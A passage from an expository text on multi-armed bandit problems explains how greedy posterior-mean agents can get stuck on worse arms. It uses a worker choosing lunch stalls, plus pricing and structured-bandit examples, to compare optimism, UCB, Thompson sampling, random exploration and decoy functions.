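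An optimal discounted policy therefore has linear regret, just as the posterior-mean rule does. It can be optimal and still have linear regret because regret weights losses in all rounds equally, while an agent with d = 0.99 gives a loss in round 1,000 about 0.004% of the weight of a loss in round 1. An agent that plans over all T rounds without discounting has the lowest possible Bayesian regret. Its regret therefore can't exceed that of Thompson sampling, which grows roughly like √T. So planning ahead does avoid linear regret if the plan covers the whole period over which losses count.

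### When each agent plans for only a few rounds

Suppose the office hires a new temp every week. Each temp reads her predecessors' lunch notes, chooses stalls to maximize her expected number of good lunches over her own five days, and leaves on Friday. Everyone knows that stall A's share is 65% and has a uniform prior for B's. With five lunches left, trying B is worthwhile only if A's share is below 63.6%, so the first temp eats at A all week. She learns nothing about B, so every later temp starts with the same beliefs and also eats only at A. B is better with probability 0.35, and the office loses about 0.06 good lunches per day on average, indefinitely. An employee who was staying for 80 days would have tried B on the first day.

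Longer contracts raise the break-even share, but it stays below 1 for any fixed length, so A's share can always be high enough that nobody tries B. This example assumes everyone knows A's share exactly, but Banihashem and colleagues prove in their 2026 paper on exploration episodes that the failure also occurs when both arms are uncertain.

In this model, time is divided into episodes of m rounds, with m at least 2. A new agent controls each episode, sees the full record of earlier choices and rewards, and follows a plan that maximises its own expected utility. Rewards are 0 or 1, and the agents share independent Beta priors for two arms with different prior means. An agent's utility can be the sum, the maximum or the minimum of its rewards. The maximum fits someone who asks an AI system for several drafts of a CV and keeps the best one. The main theorem covers any utility function that never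 falls when a reward rises, doesn't depend on the order of the rewards, and isn't constant.

Agents can also skip a round, and choosing an arm carries a small selection cost. The cost removes exploration that happens only because an agent is indifferent between the arms. For example, if only the best reward counts, an agent that succeeds in the first round gains nothing from the second, so it skips to avoid the cost. Without a cost or the option to skip, it might pick an arm at random, and over many episodes these random picks would reveal the better arm.

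By the theorem, if the cost is small enough, then with positive probability the arm with the lower prior mean is better by a fixed margin and yet agents try it only a bounded number of times. Bayesian regret after T episodes is then at least c₀·(T − N₀), where the constants c₀ > 0 and N₀ do not depend on T.

The one-round proof doesn't extend to agents who plan ahead, because they sometimes choose the arm with the lower posterior mean. Banihashem and colleagues give an example with two rounds, where the agent scores 1 only if both succeed. Its beliefs about the two arms are Beta(2, 9), with mean 0.182, and Beta(1, 5), with mean 0.167. The probability of two successes is 2/11 × 3/12 = 1/22 for the first arm and 1/6 × 2/7 = 1/21 for the second. The agent therefore starts with the second arm, which has the better chance of two successes because a first success raises the estimate of the less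 familiar arm by more.

In the new proof, Banihashem and colleagues look for a point at which trying arm 2 can no longer be useful within an episode. Suppose arm 2 is so far behind that even m − 1 successes in a row would leave its posterior mean below arm 1's. They show that no agent will then begin its episode with arm 2. Roughly, an agent that did so would use arm 1 for the rest of the episode, since nothing it saw could put arm 2 ahead. The order of rewards doesn't affect the score, so the agent would do equally well to try arm 2 in the last round instead. But information is of no use to the agent in the last round, so it prefers the arm with the higher mean.

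Arm 2 can fall this far behind even when it is the better arm. If its prior is Beta(α, β), slightly more than (m−1)·β/α failures at the start are enough, because m − 1 successes would then not bring its posterior mean back even to its prior mean. Arm 1's posterior mean must also stay close to its prior mean. If the prior gap is g, a martingale argument like the one for single rounds shows that, with probability at least g/4, arm 1's posterior mean never falls by more than g/4. The arms are independent, so both events can happen together, even when arm 2's true mean reward is close to 1.

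With the worker's original priors, Beta(2, 1) for A and Beta(1, 1) for B, and five-day temps, the proof relies on five bad lunches at B. The belief about B is then Beta(1, 6), and four good lunches would raise its mean to only 5/11, about 0.45. A's mean stays above 0.625 with probability at least 1/24. If 90% of B's lunches are actually good, the chance of five bad ones in a row is only 1 in 100,000. The guarantee is therefore very weak, although real temps would often give up on B after fewer than five bad lunches.

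In general the guaranteed probability shrinks exponentially as m grows, and Banihashem and colleagues leave open how fast the true probability falls. Their proof relies on Beta priors and on every agent seeing the full record. It extends to more than two arms only when two of them look much better than the rest at the start. Within those limits, no fixed planning horizon is long enough for the average loss to shrink to zero. Agents must either plan further ahead as T grows or have some reason to explore beyond their own interest.

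## How much optimism prevents the failure

An agent that plans over the whole horizon avoids linear regret, but exact planning is rarely practical when several arms are uncertain. Looking only one round ahead and adding a bonus to each arm's index takes much less computation. The bonus is larger for more uncertain arms, so the agent returns to neglected arms without having to calculate the value of another trial. A fixed amount of optimism makes learning failures rarer, but preventing them requires optimism that grows with the number of rounds.

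### A scale from pessimism to optimism

In Banihashem and colleagues' model, an η-optimistic agent that has tried an arm n times sets the arm's index to its sample mean plus √(η/n), and an η-pessimistic agent subtracts √(η/n) instead. Both indices are limited to between 0 and 1. With η = 0, both agents follow the sample-mean rule. For any fixed n, the true mean reward lies between the two indices with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−2η), which is 73% for η = 1 and 99.9% for η = 4.

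The optimist's index is an upper confidence bound (UCB). A Bayesian can instead use an upper quantile of the posterior, such as the 95% quantile, which the arm's mean reward has a 5% probability of exceeding, given the agent's beliefs. *Finite-Time Logarithmic Bayes Regret Upper Bounds* (2023) writes such an index as the posterior mean plus the width of a confidence interval.

Suppose the worker has had 11 good lunches out of 20 at a familiar stall and two out of five at a newer one. Her choice depends on the index:

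| Index | Familiar stall | Newer stall | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic, η = 1 | 0.326 | 0 | familiar |
| Sample mean | 0.550 | 0.400 | familiar |
| Posterior mean, uniform prior | 0.545 | 0.429 | familiar |
| 95% quantile, uniform prior | 0.714 | 0.729 | newer |
| Optimistic, η = 1 | 0.774 | 0.847 | newer |

Instead of adding a bonus, Thompson sampling takes one random draw from each arm's posterior and picks the arm with the largest draw. The chance of picking an arm therefore equals the posterior probability that it is the best. Here the worker would go to the newer stall 29% of the time. After the first five days in the original story, when her beliefs were Beta(4, 3) for A and Beta(1, 2) for B, she would have a 21% chance of returning to B on day 6. Under the posterior-mean rule, she had a 91% chance of never returning if half of A's lunches were good.

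### Why a fixed bonus is not enough

Suppose the worker uses the optimistic index with η = 1 to choose between a stall that serves good lunches 70% of the time and one that does so 60% of the time. If her first three lunches at the better stall are bad, its index falls to 0 + √(1/3) ≈ 0.577. As she keeps eating at the other stall, its bonus shrinks and its index approaches 0.6. The better stall's index stays at 0.577 because she has stopped going there. She will return only if a run of bad lunches lowers the other stall's index below 0.577.

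Three bad lunches in a row at the better stall have a probability of 0.3³ = 2.7%. With η = 2 it would take six to put her off, with a probability of about 0.07%, and with η = 4 it would take twelve, with a probability of about 1 in 2 million. Less extreme records can also put her off, but for those too the amount of bad luck required grows in proportion to η, so its probability falls exponentially.

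The lower bound that Banihashem and colleagues prove for η-confident agents shrinks in the same way. For a small gap, it is e^(−O(η)), where O(η) means at most a constant times η. The bound also covers agents who are optimistic about one arm and pessimistic about the other, or who give recent rewards more weight.

Their Theorem 4.1 gives an upper limit for optimists. If every agent is η-optimistic and the arms' mean rewards differ by Δ, regret after T rounds is at most

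C · [T · Δ · (1 + log(1/Δ)) · e^(−cη) + η/Δ],

where C and c are positive constants. The first term covers the cases in which the better arm's index falls too low at some point, and it assumes that the agents then lose Δ in every round. The second term is the cost of exploring. In the remaining cases, the better arm's index always stays above the midpoint between the two mean rewards. After about η/Δ² trials, the worse arm's index is below that midpoint, so the agents stop choosing it.

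Banihashem and colleagues bound the first term by grouping the possible sample sizes into blocks and bounding the probability of a bad estimate for each block. Adding up that probability over all T rounds instead would multiply the term by another factor of T.

More optimism reduces the first term but raises the second. If we set the constants to one and ignore the logarithmic factor, the total is smallest at η = ln(TΔ²). For Δ = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, this gives η ≈ 4.6 and a total of about 56. Over a million rounds, keeping η at 4.6 raises the total to 1,046, while increasing η to 9.2 gives 102. The best η rises by about 2.3 each time T grows tenfold, so it grows like log T.

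Too much optimism is safer than too little. Under Theorem 4.4, agents' optimism can vary between η and a higher level η_max, and the only change to the bound is that η_max/Δ replaces η/Δ. This term grows linearly with η_max, whereas the first term grows exponentially as η decreases.

### Bonuses that grow with time

The best-known UCB rule is UCB1, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, derived from earlier index rules. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the UCB approach back to work by Lai and Robbins in 1985. UCB1 tries each arm once and then chooses the arm with the highest value of

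sample mean + √((2 ln t)/n),

where t is the number of rounds so far. This makes η equal to 2 ln t. If the agent ignores an arm, n stays the same while t keeps growing, so the arm's index rises until the agent tries it again.

The proof that UCB1 works is short. Suppose each arm's true mean reward is within one bonus of its sample mean. The better arm's index is then at least its true mean μ₁, and the worse arm's index is at most μ₂ plus two bonuses. The agent can therefore choose the worse arm only if two bonuses cover the gap, that is, if

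2√((2 ln t)/n) ≥ Δ, or n ≤ (8 ln t)/Δ².

For a given number of trials, the probability that a sample mean errs by more than the bonus in the harmful direction is at most 1/t⁴. This probability shrinks fast enough that such errors add only a constant to the expected regret. Auer and colleagues conclude that expected regret with two arms is at most (8 ln T)/Δ plus about 4.3Δ.

A fixed quantile fails for the same reason. If the worker has a uniform prior and her index is the 95% quantile, three bad lunches lower the better stall's index to 0.527. The 60% stall's index settles at 0.6, so she can get stuck just as she did with η = 1. Banihashem and colleagues prove that choosing by the 1−ζ quantile makes an agent η-confident for an η of order ln(1/ζ), plus a term that depends on the strength of the prior and the amount of initial data. Using the 99.9% quantile instead of the 95% quantile makes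 failure less likely, but η still doesn't grow with T.

Kaufmann, Cappe and Garivier (2012), in *On Bayesian Upper Confidence Bounds for Bandit Problems*, solved this with Bayes-UCB, a rule that raises the quantile over time. The quantile is roughly 1 − 1/t, so ln(1/ζ) grows like ln t. After three bad lunches, the better stall's index would be 1 − t^(−1/4), which is 0.60 at round 40 and 0.70 at round 125. At about round 130, it would overtake the index of a stall that had served 60% good lunches throughout, and the worker would go back to the better stall.

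*On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation* (Kaufmann, 2016) gives the exact quantile as 1 − 1/(t(log t)^c), where c is a constant. The 2012 guarantee covered rewards of 0 and 1 with uniform priors. Kaufmann extended it, for a slight variant of the rule, to many other reward distributions and to any prior whose density is positive over the whole range of possible means. The result holds for each fixed set of mean rewards, so the prior doesn't have to be correct. But the guarantee only concerns how regret grows in the long run, so a very wrong prior can still cause high regret for a long time.

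In the long run, Bayes-UCB exactly matches Lai and Robbins's logarithmic lower limit on regret. Under that limit, a rule that does well on every problem must eventually choose a worse arm at least about (ln T)/D times, where D measures how easily the arms can be told apart from their rewards. For the 60% and 70% stalls, D is about 0.0226, which gives roughly 410 lunches at the worse stall in 10,000 rounds, a loss of about 41 good lunches. UCB1's guarantee allows up to about 7,400 lunches there. Thompson sampling also reaches the Lai–Robbins rate for some priors, and it performed about as well as Bayes-UCB in Kaufmann's simulations.

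Thompson sampling keeps exploring because it occasionally draws extreme values. Banihashem and colleagues also consider a milder version that replaces any draw falling outside an arm's η-confidence interval with the nearest endpoint. With η fixed, the neglected arm's draw can never exceed a fixed limit, and the failure returns. With η of order log T, the limits almost never change a draw.

### Pessimists and a few optimists

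Pessimism does not protect a worker from failing to explore, because it makes her doubt the alternative stall more than her favourite. In the table above, pessimism with η = 1 takes 0.224 off the familiar stall's average and 0.400 off the newer stall's. The newer stall's full penalty is 0.447, but the index stops at zero. If she then stays with the familiar stall, its penalty shrinks with every visit while the other stall's remains the same.

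Banihashem and colleagues' Theorem 3.12 gives pessimists the same lower bound on the probability of failure as the sample-mean rule, without the factor e^(−O(η)). Agents can have different levels of pessimism, but the number of initial samples of each arm must be large compared with the highest level. With very little data, a strong pessimist may give both arms an index of zero and choose between them by coin toss, which is a kind of exploration.

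A few optimists can make up for many pessimists if every agent sees the full record. In Theorem 4.5, each agent is independently an optimist with probability q, and the others can use any index within √(η_max/n) of the sample mean. The regret bound is the same as before, except that the exploration term becomes η_max/(qΔ).

The optimists collect the data on the better arm. Once that arm has about η_max/Δ² samples, even a pessimist's index for it is close to its true mean, so the other agents can choose the worse arm only about η_max/Δ² more times. The wait for enough optimists to arrive is proportional to 1/q, where q is the fraction of agents who are optimists. If 1% of agents are optimists, the exploration term is 100 times larger than if all of them are, but it still doesn't grow in proportion to T.

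These optimists must be strongly optimistic, with η of order log T, because otherwise the first term of the bound still grows linearly. The result also applies to a single person, so if the worker used a UCB index with such an η on a random 1% of days and the posterior-mean rule on the rest, her regret would grow only logarithmically. However, the proof's constants are too large to predict how she would do in practice. For Δ = 0.1 and η = ln 10,000 ≈ 9.2, the bound on the number of times optimists choose the worse arm is about 59,000, nearly six times the number of rounds.

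### The failure in simulations

Banihashem and colleagues also simulated agents at different points on the scale, from pessimists to optimists, choosing between two arms. The arms' mean rewards were 0.55 and 0.45 in one experiment and 0.51 and 0.49 in another. They ran each simulation 1,000 times, with 1,000 rounds per run. For each round t, they plotted the share of runs in which the agents chose only the worse arm from round t to the end.

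Failures were common, but less so when agents were more optimistic (larger η). The researchers extended the runs with larger η to 10,000 rounds to make the rarer failures easier to see. They also checked whether the lower failure rates came from their strict definition of failure, which doesn't allow a single late choice of the better arm, but allowing a few such choices made little difference.

The early part of each curve is the best evidence of lasting failure, because near the end a run counts even if the agents have chosen the worse arm only in the last few rounds. The experiment with the gap of 0.02 is also harder to interpret. Telling the arms apart takes on the order of 1/0.02² = 2,500 trials, so no rule could do it reliably in 1,000 rounds, and the most an agent could lose was 20.

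### Forcing random trials

An agent can also explore without measuring its uncertainty. Under the ε-greedy rule, it picks a random arm with probability ε and otherwise picks the arm with the highest average reward. Even a small ε keeps the agent from abandoning any arm for good.

If ε is constant, however, the agent never stops losing reward to exploration. With two arms, half of the random trials go to the worse one, for an average loss of εΔ/2 per round. For the 60% and 70% stalls and ε = 0.1, that is 0.005 good lunches a day. The posterior-mean worker loses about 0.018 a day on average, because she has an 18% chance of eating at the better stall at most once. Random trials therefore lose less in the long run, although regret is still linear. But a worker who relies on them and starts out preferring the worse stall visits the better one only about once in 20 days, so she would need about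 2,000 days to collect 100 lunches there.

Auer and colleagues show that regret becomes logarithmic if ε falls in proportion to 1/t. The number of random trials then grows like log T. If ε fell like 1/t² instead, the expected total number of random trials would be finite, and the agent could again get stuck on the worse arm.

The guarantee requires a known lower bound d on the gap between the mean rewards of the best arm and the next best. In round t, the rule sets ε, the probability of choosing at random, to cK/(d²t) or 1, whichever is smaller, where K is the number of arms and c is a tuning constant. With two arms, d = 0.1 and c = 5, the agent chooses completely at random for the first 1,000 rounds. By round 10,000 it has made about 3,300 random choices, and if the gap is 0.1, they have reduced its expected total reward by about 165.

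Auer and colleagues tested the rule on seven problems with two or ten arms, using 100 runs of 100,000 rounds. With the best value of c for each problem, it almost always beat the UCB rules. But no single value worked well on all seven problems, and performance usually dropped quickly when c was wrong. Regret grew linearly when c was too small and was logarithmic but high when c was too large. A version of UCB1 that also estimates each arm's variance did nearly as well in most cases without such tuning, although Auer and colleagues could not prove a regret bound for it.

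Random trials are especially wasteful when there are many arms of different quality, because the agent tests a hopeless arm as often as a promising one. With a UCB rule, the agent mostly tries arms that might still be the best.

### When the horizon is short

All these rules give up some reward early to explore and benefit later, so the posterior-mean rule may earn more if there are few rounds. It earned more than both a UCB rule and Thompson sampling in the clinical trials simulated by Villar and colleagues.

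The guarantees for optimism are uninformative at such short horizons, so they don't contradict these results. With a gap of 0.2 and 148 rounds, as in the trial with two treatments, UCB1's regret bound is about 200, but an agent who always chose the worse arm would lose only 30. With a gap of 0.1, the bound first falls below the largest possible loss after about 7,100 rounds.

The posterior-mean rule's advantage probably doesn't last long, though. After 148 patients, its regret was 6.2, compared with 8.0 for the UCB rule. If the posterior-mean rule continues to lose about 0.035 successes per patient from getting stuck, and the UCB rule's regret grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of patients, the UCB rule would catch up after about 70 more patients. In the trial with four treatments and 423 patients, the same rough calculation gives about 300 more patients.

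Exploration can still be worthwhile when the horizon is short. The Gittins index beat the posterior-mean rule in both of those trials. Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier show in *On the efficiency of Bayesian bandit algorithms* that the exact Bayesian plan can be computed for moderate horizons, and it outperformed competing rules in their simulations. UCB1 does badly in short trials because its bonus is too large for the number of rounds remaining.

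The amount of optimism should therefore depend on the horizon. In the simplified calculation above, the best η is ln(TΔ²) when T exceeds 1/Δ², which is 100 rounds for a gap of 0.1, and zero otherwise. Kaufmann also studies UCB rules whose exploration rate falls as the agent observes an arm more often. Approximations to the optimal Bayesian plan suggest such rates, and the rules perform better in simulations while still matching the Lai–Robbins limit in the long run.

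## When one arm's rewards reveal another's

Optimism, planning and random trials all push an agent towards arms it would otherwise neglect. It may not need them if the arm it already uses also gives it information about the others. Suppose the worker learns that one of two stalls serves good lunches 60% of the time and the other 40%, but not which is which. Each lunch at either stall is then evidence about both, and the posterior-mean rule is optimal for any number of days.

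Shared information doesn't always help this much. A seller who knows that demand follows one of two curves can settle on the price at which both curves predict the same sales, and never find out which curve is right.

### Swapped arms

Let ξ be the worker's probability that stall 1 is better. Her posterior means are 0.4 + 0.2ξ for stall 1 and 0.6 − 0.2ξ for stall 2, so under the posterior-mean rule she chooses stall 1 when ξ is above 1/2.

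A good lunch at stall 1 is 1.5 times as likely if stall 1 is the better one (0.6/0.4), so it multiplies the odds in favour of stall 1 by 1.5. A bad lunch at stall 2 has the same effect. A bad lunch at stall 1 or a good lunch at stall 2 divides the odds by 1.5. So if stall 1 is better, her odds rise with probability 0.6 and fall with probability 0.4 each day, whichever stall she visits.

Her choice today therefore doesn't affect what she will know tomorrow, so she gains nothing from exploring. The best plan is to choose the arm with the higher posterior mean every day.

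The same argument works for any two shares that add up to 1, a case that Bradt, Johnson and Karlin proved in 1956. They also conjectured the result for shares that don't add up to 1 and checked it for up to eight rounds, as Chen, Lin and Zhang (2022) recount in *A Confirmation of a Conjecture on the Feldman's Two-armed Bandit Problem*. In 1962 Feldman proved the result for any number of rounds and any two reward distributions.

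Feldman's theorem is less obvious, because the stall that looks worse can now be the more informative one. Suppose the shares are 50% and 10%, and ξ = 0.6. The worker will pick the better stall tomorrow with probability 74% after a lunch at stall 2, compared with 66% after a lunch at stall 1. That difference adds 0.08 × 0.4 = 0.032 expected good lunches tomorrow, but going to stall 2 today gives up 0.34 − 0.26 = 0.08. So going to stall 2 isn't worthwhile with two days left or, by Feldman's theorem, with any number of days left.

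### Never trying an arm without making a mistake

If the shares are again 60% and 40% and the worker starts with ξ = 0.6, her posterior means are 0.52 and 0.48. The prior gap is 0.04, so by the theorem about untried arms, the probability that she never visits stall 2 is at least 0.04.

The true probability is 0.2 if she goes to stall 2 whenever the two are level. Her odds that stall 1 is better start at 1.5, so she first tries stall 2 when her bad lunches at stall 1 outnumber her good ones by one. This eventually happens with probability 0.4/0.6 = 2/3 if stall 1 is better, and with certainty if stall 2 is better. The probability that she never tries stall 2 is therefore 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2. The bound is a fifth of the true value because the lead settles at 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, not 1.

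In all of these cases, stall 1 is the better one. A fifth of workers with these beliefs never try stall 2, and they lose nothing by it. Never trying an arm doesn't show that an agent has failed to learn, because the agent may have learned about that arm from the other one.

The workers who do switch also end up at the better stall. Their odds move in the right direction 60% of the time wherever they eat, so their beliefs converge on the truth. However long she stays, a worker eats at the worse stall an average of 12 times, for a total regret of 2.4 good lunches.

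The earlier results on linear regret don't apply here because Banihashem and colleagues prove them for priors under which arm 2 might have the highest possible mean reward, whatever arm 1's mean reward is. In this example, if stall 1's share is 60%, stall 2's must be 40%.

### Other problems in which one round ahead is enough

*On the Many-armed Bandit Problem* (Rodman, 1978) extends Feldman's result to two models with many arms and two reward distributions. Chen and colleagues extended Feldman's result to agents with goals other than maximizing their expected total reward. They prove that always choosing the arm more likely to be the better one is optimal for every starting belief and every starting sum of money if and only if the agent would prefer the better arm's distribution for a single round, however much money it already had.

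With rewards of 0 and 1, anyone who prefers more to less meets this condition. So for every k, no other strategy gives the worker a higher chance of at least k good lunches in n days. With other rewards, the condition can fail. If one slot machine pays $3 half the time and another always pays $1, the first has the higher mean, but someone who needs only $1 for the bus should play the second.

The posterior-mean rule can also be optimal when arms are independent. In *A Class of Bandit Problems Yielding Myopic Optimal Strategies*, Banks and Sundaram (1992) study such arms when each has one of the same two reward distributions. For example, each stall in town might be either a 60% stall or a 40% stall, regardless of the others. Banks and Sundaram prove that an arm's Gittins index rises with the probability that the arm is of the better type. Its posterior mean does too, so both rank the arms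 in the same order, and the posterior-mean rule is the only optimal strategy at every discount factor.

With only two types of arm, the mean fixes the agent's whole belief about an arm, so two different beliefs can't share a mean as Beta(1, 1) and Beta(100, 100) do. The worker also can't get stuck at a 40% stall while a 60% stall is available. If she kept eating at the 40% stall, her probability that it was a good one would fall towards zero, and some other stall would then have a higher posterior mean.

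However, the posterior-mean rule isn't always optimal, even when the prior has only two possibilities. Kelley (1974), in *A Note on the Bernoulli Two-Armed Bandit Problem*, considered two arms whose pair of success probabilities is either (a, b) or (c, d), and worked out exactly which values make the rule optimal. It fails, for example, when stall A's share is 50% in either case, while stall B's is 80% or 10% with equal probability. B's mean is then 45%, so the worker goes to A. Her lunches there give her no information about B, since A's share is the same in both cases, so she never learns which share B has. She loses 0.3 good lunches a day if B's share is 80%, or 0.15 on average across the two cases.

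*Further Contributions to the "Two-Armed Bandit" Problem* (Keener, 1985) shows that the optimal rule for such problems, with two possible states of the world and an infinite horizon, is to choose one arm when the agent's probability for the first state is above a fixed threshold and the other arm when it is below. The posterior-mean rule also uses a threshold, but it can be the wrong one. The worker who looks one day ahead tries B only if her probability that its share is 80% exceeds 57%. Even with only two lunches left, she should try it at 45%.

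### A price that carries no information

Stall A keeps the worker ignorant because its share is the same in both cases. A shop can have the same problem with a price. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, study a seller who offers a price to one customer after another and sees only whether each one buys. As in Rothschild's model, each price is an arm, and the revenue from the customer is the reward. The seller knows that one of two demand curves is correct. In their main example, the probability that a customer buys at price p is either

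1.4 − 0.9p (the steep curve) or 0.8 − 0.3p (the flat curve),

for prices between 0.5 and 1.5. If the steep curve is correct, the best price is 0.78, which earns 0.544 per customer on average. If the flat curve is correct, the best price is 1.33, which earns 0.533.

The curves cross at a price of 1, where half of the customers buy in either case, so neither a sale nor a refusal changes the seller's belief. Harrison and colleagues call such a price uninformative.

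The seller follows the posterior-mean rule and charges the price with the highest expected revenue from the next customer. The table shows how that price depends on the seller's belief.

| Probability of the flat curve | Price charged | Chance of a sale, steep curve | Chance of a sale, flat curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
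| 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

A seller who starts with a belief of 0.50 in the flat curve charges 0.92. If the first customer refuses, the belief rises to 0.528 and the price to 0.93, because the flat curve predicts more refusals at prices below 1 and has a higher optimal price. If the customer buys, the belief falls to 0.477 and the price to 0.91.

As the belief approaches 2/3, the price approaches 1 and each customer reveals less. When the belief is close to 2/3, one customer moves it toward or away from 2/3 by only about 16% of the remaining distance. Harrison and colleagues prove that with two straight demand curves, the belief can never cross the value that leads to the uninformative price.

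This makes it possible to calculate how often the seller gets stuck. The belief starts at 1/2 and can end only at 0, where the seller has correctly identified the steep curve, or at 2/3, where the seller is stuck. Because the belief is a martingale, its average final value must be 1/2, so it ends at 2/3 with probability (1/2)/(2/3) = 3/4. If the flat curve is correct, the belief can't converge to 0, so the seller always gets stuck. The flat curve is correct with probability 1/2, so it accounts for 1/2 of the 3/4. The remaining 1/4 comes from the steep curve, which also has probability 1/2, so the seller gets stuck in half of the cases where the steep curve is correct.

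A stuck seller earns 0.5 per customer, about 6% less than the best possible revenue under the flat curve and 8% less under the steep one. Averaged over both curves, including cases in which the seller learns the truth, the loss per customer is 0.052 times the best possible revenue from one customer. This matches Harrison and colleagues' 10,000 simulated runs, in which the average loss, in the same units, rose from 14.5 after 250 customers to 27.4 after 500, or by 0.052 per customer.

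Unlike the worker who never goes back to stall B, this seller keeps changing the price, but the changes become too small to reveal anything. The seller knows that 1 is not the best price under either curve. But it does fairly well under both, so a seller following the posterior-mean rule has no reason to give it up.

Crossing demand curves don't always stop the seller from learning. Harrison and colleagues give a second example, with S-shaped curves that cross at a price of 0.95. The best prices under the two curves, 0.80 and 3.13, are so far apart that no compromise between them does well. As the seller's belief passes 0.54, the price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12, skipping the uninformative price. The seller then learns the truth quickly, and the total loss stays bounded however many customers arrive.

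Where there is a trap, the seller can avoid it with very little exploration. Harrison and colleagues use the straight curves to test two changes to the rule. The first forbids prices too close to 1. When prices within 0.2 of 1 are forbidden, the total loss levels off at about 7. Under the second, the seller charges a fixed test price whenever the belief comes close to 2/3. With the best settings they tried, the loss after 2,000 customers was 4.1, while at the rate above it would be about 105 under the unmodified rule.

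McLennan showed in 1984 that, for some pairs of linear demand curves, the price can converge to the uninformative one even when the seller plans optimally for discounted profits.

Similar failures occur when someone repeatedly adjusts a setting, such as a dose or a machine's speed, whose effect follows an unknown line or curve. Lai and Robbins in 1982, and Keskin and Zeevi in 2018, studied controllers that estimate the relationship from past results and then act as if the estimate were correct. Such a controller can settle on the wrong setting, because results from nearly identical settings reveal little about the effect of a different one. Harrison and colleagues' formula gives the exact probability of failure for straight demand curves, so Banihashem and colleagues understate the pricing result when they describe this whole group of results as proving only that the probability is positive.

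### Decoys

*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* shows what kind of shared information is enough for a rule similar to, but not the same as, the posterior-mean rule. The agent has a finite list of reward functions, each giving a mean reward for every arm, and knows that one is correct. In each round, it finds the function that best fits its data by least squares and chooses the arm with the highest mean reward under that function.

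Whether this rule succeeds depends on what the agent would conclude if it knew one arm's mean reward exactly. A suboptimal arm is self-identifiable if its exact mean reward, together with the list, is enough to prove that some other arm is better. The problem is self-identifiable if every suboptimal arm is.

If it doesn't hold, the list contains a decoy. A decoy is a false reward function that gives the correct mean reward for its own best arm, but that arm is actually suboptimal. An agent that believes the decoy chooses this arm, gets the rewards it expects, and has no reason to change its mind.

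The swapped stalls have no decoy. The worse stall's share is 40%, and the only function on the list that gives it 40% gives the other stall 60%. There is also no decoy if the agent knows the best arm's mean reward but not which arm it is, because any arm with a lower mean must be suboptimal.

Stall A's share is 50%, and stall B's is either 80% or 10%. If B's share is 80%, the function that puts it at 10% is a decoy, because it makes A the best stall and gets A's share right. If B's share is 10%, there is no decoy, because the worker will find out how bad B is if she keeps eating there.

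The paper's main theorem has two parts. With K arms, and writing Γ for the smallest difference between two functions' values at an arm where they differ (one of the two being the true function in the first part and the decoy in the second):

- If the problem is self-identifiable, regret after t rounds is at most T₀ + (K/Γ)² · O(log t), whatever data the agent collected in its T₀ initial rounds.
- If there is a decoy and the agent starts with one sample of each arm, then with probability at least e^(−O(K/Γ²)) it chooses the decoy's best arm in every later round. Regret is therefore linear.

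For the first part, suppose the agent has chosen a suboptimal arm on the order of K·(log t)/Γ² times. The arm's average reward is then almost certainly within Γ/2 of its true mean. Any function that gives this arm the wrong mean now fits the data worse than the true function does, so the agent can't select it. The agent must select a function that gives the arm its true mean, and by self-identifiability some other arm is best under that function, so the agent doesn't choose the suboptimal arm again.

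The proof of the second part, like the earlier proof for two independent arms, combines two unlucky events. The initial samples of all the other arms happen to match the decoy's predictions, and the average reward of the decoy's best arm stays close to its true mean from then on. The decoy then fits the data best in every round.

The real probability can be much higher than the guaranteed one, which can be tiny. In the example with stalls A and B, suppose B's share is 80% and the worker has eaten once at each. If her lunch at B was bad, the function with 10% fits better, so she goes to A and never returns. A bad first lunch at B alone has a probability of 20%. Yet the problem is easy for anyone willing to explore, because a few more lunches at B would almost certainly distinguish 80% from 10%.

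### How common decoys are

The paper shows that decoys exist for almost every problem in several standard families. One is the linear family, in which an arm's mean reward is a sum of separate effects. For example, a coffee machine might have two switches, one for a fine or coarse grind and one for hot or cool water. A fine grind adds 0.5 to the coffee's score and a coarse one subtracts 0.5. Hot water adds 0.2 and cool water subtracts 0.2. The best coffee, made with a fine grind and hot water, scores 0.7.

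Someone who makes fine, cool coffee gets 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. They would get the same score if a fine grind added only 0.2 and cool water added 0.1, but then fine and cool would be the best setting. This second, incorrect pair of effects is a decoy. Each cup gives information about all four settings, but only about the sum of the two effects, which is the same for both pairs. The paper's general method for finding a decoy is to flip the switch that matters least and then look for effects that would make the new setting the best.

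Another family contains all reward functions that change only gradually from one arm to the next, as revenue might change with price. In this family, any suboptimal arm with a mean reward above zero has a decoy, a function that peaks at that arm, matches its true mean reward there, and falls on both sides as steeply as the family allows. The agent can't rule out the decoy by pulling only that arm.

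The third example is a family of parabolas of known width, where the agent doesn't know the position or height of the peak. Suppose the arms are the numbers 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and the true curve is 0.5 − (x − 0.6)². Arm 0.5 gives 0.49, so a parabola with its peak at 0.5 and a height of 0.49 is a decoy, the kind used in the paper's proof. An agent stuck there has linear regret, but loses only 0.01 per round. Decoys further from the true peak cause larger losses. For example, a parabola with its peak at 0.2 and a height of 0.34 also agrees with the true curve at its own peak, and an agent stuck there loses 0.16 per round.

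The paper's theorem for infinite lists of functions uses a safety margin ε. The rule succeeds if knowing a suboptimal arm's mean reward to within ε is enough to prove that the arm is suboptimal. It can fail if the list contains a decoy and every function within ε of it. Some problems meet neither condition. Failure is also harder to prove for infinite lists, because the best-fitting function may keep changing forever even though the agent always chooses the same arm.

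The paper extends its finite-list theorem to agents whose circumstances vary from round to round, and there the rule succeeds more often.

### Fitting one model or averaging over all of them

For the swapped stalls with a starting belief of 1/2, the least-squares rule and the posterior-mean rule make the same choices, except perhaps when breaking ties. In other problems they can behave very differently, because the least-squares rule picks the best arm under its single best-fitting function, while the posterior-mean rule averages over every function that might be true. The posterior-mean rule can therefore pick an arm that isn't the best under any of those functions.

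Suppose the seller with the straight demand curves can charge only 0.8, 1 or 1.3. The mean revenues per customer are:

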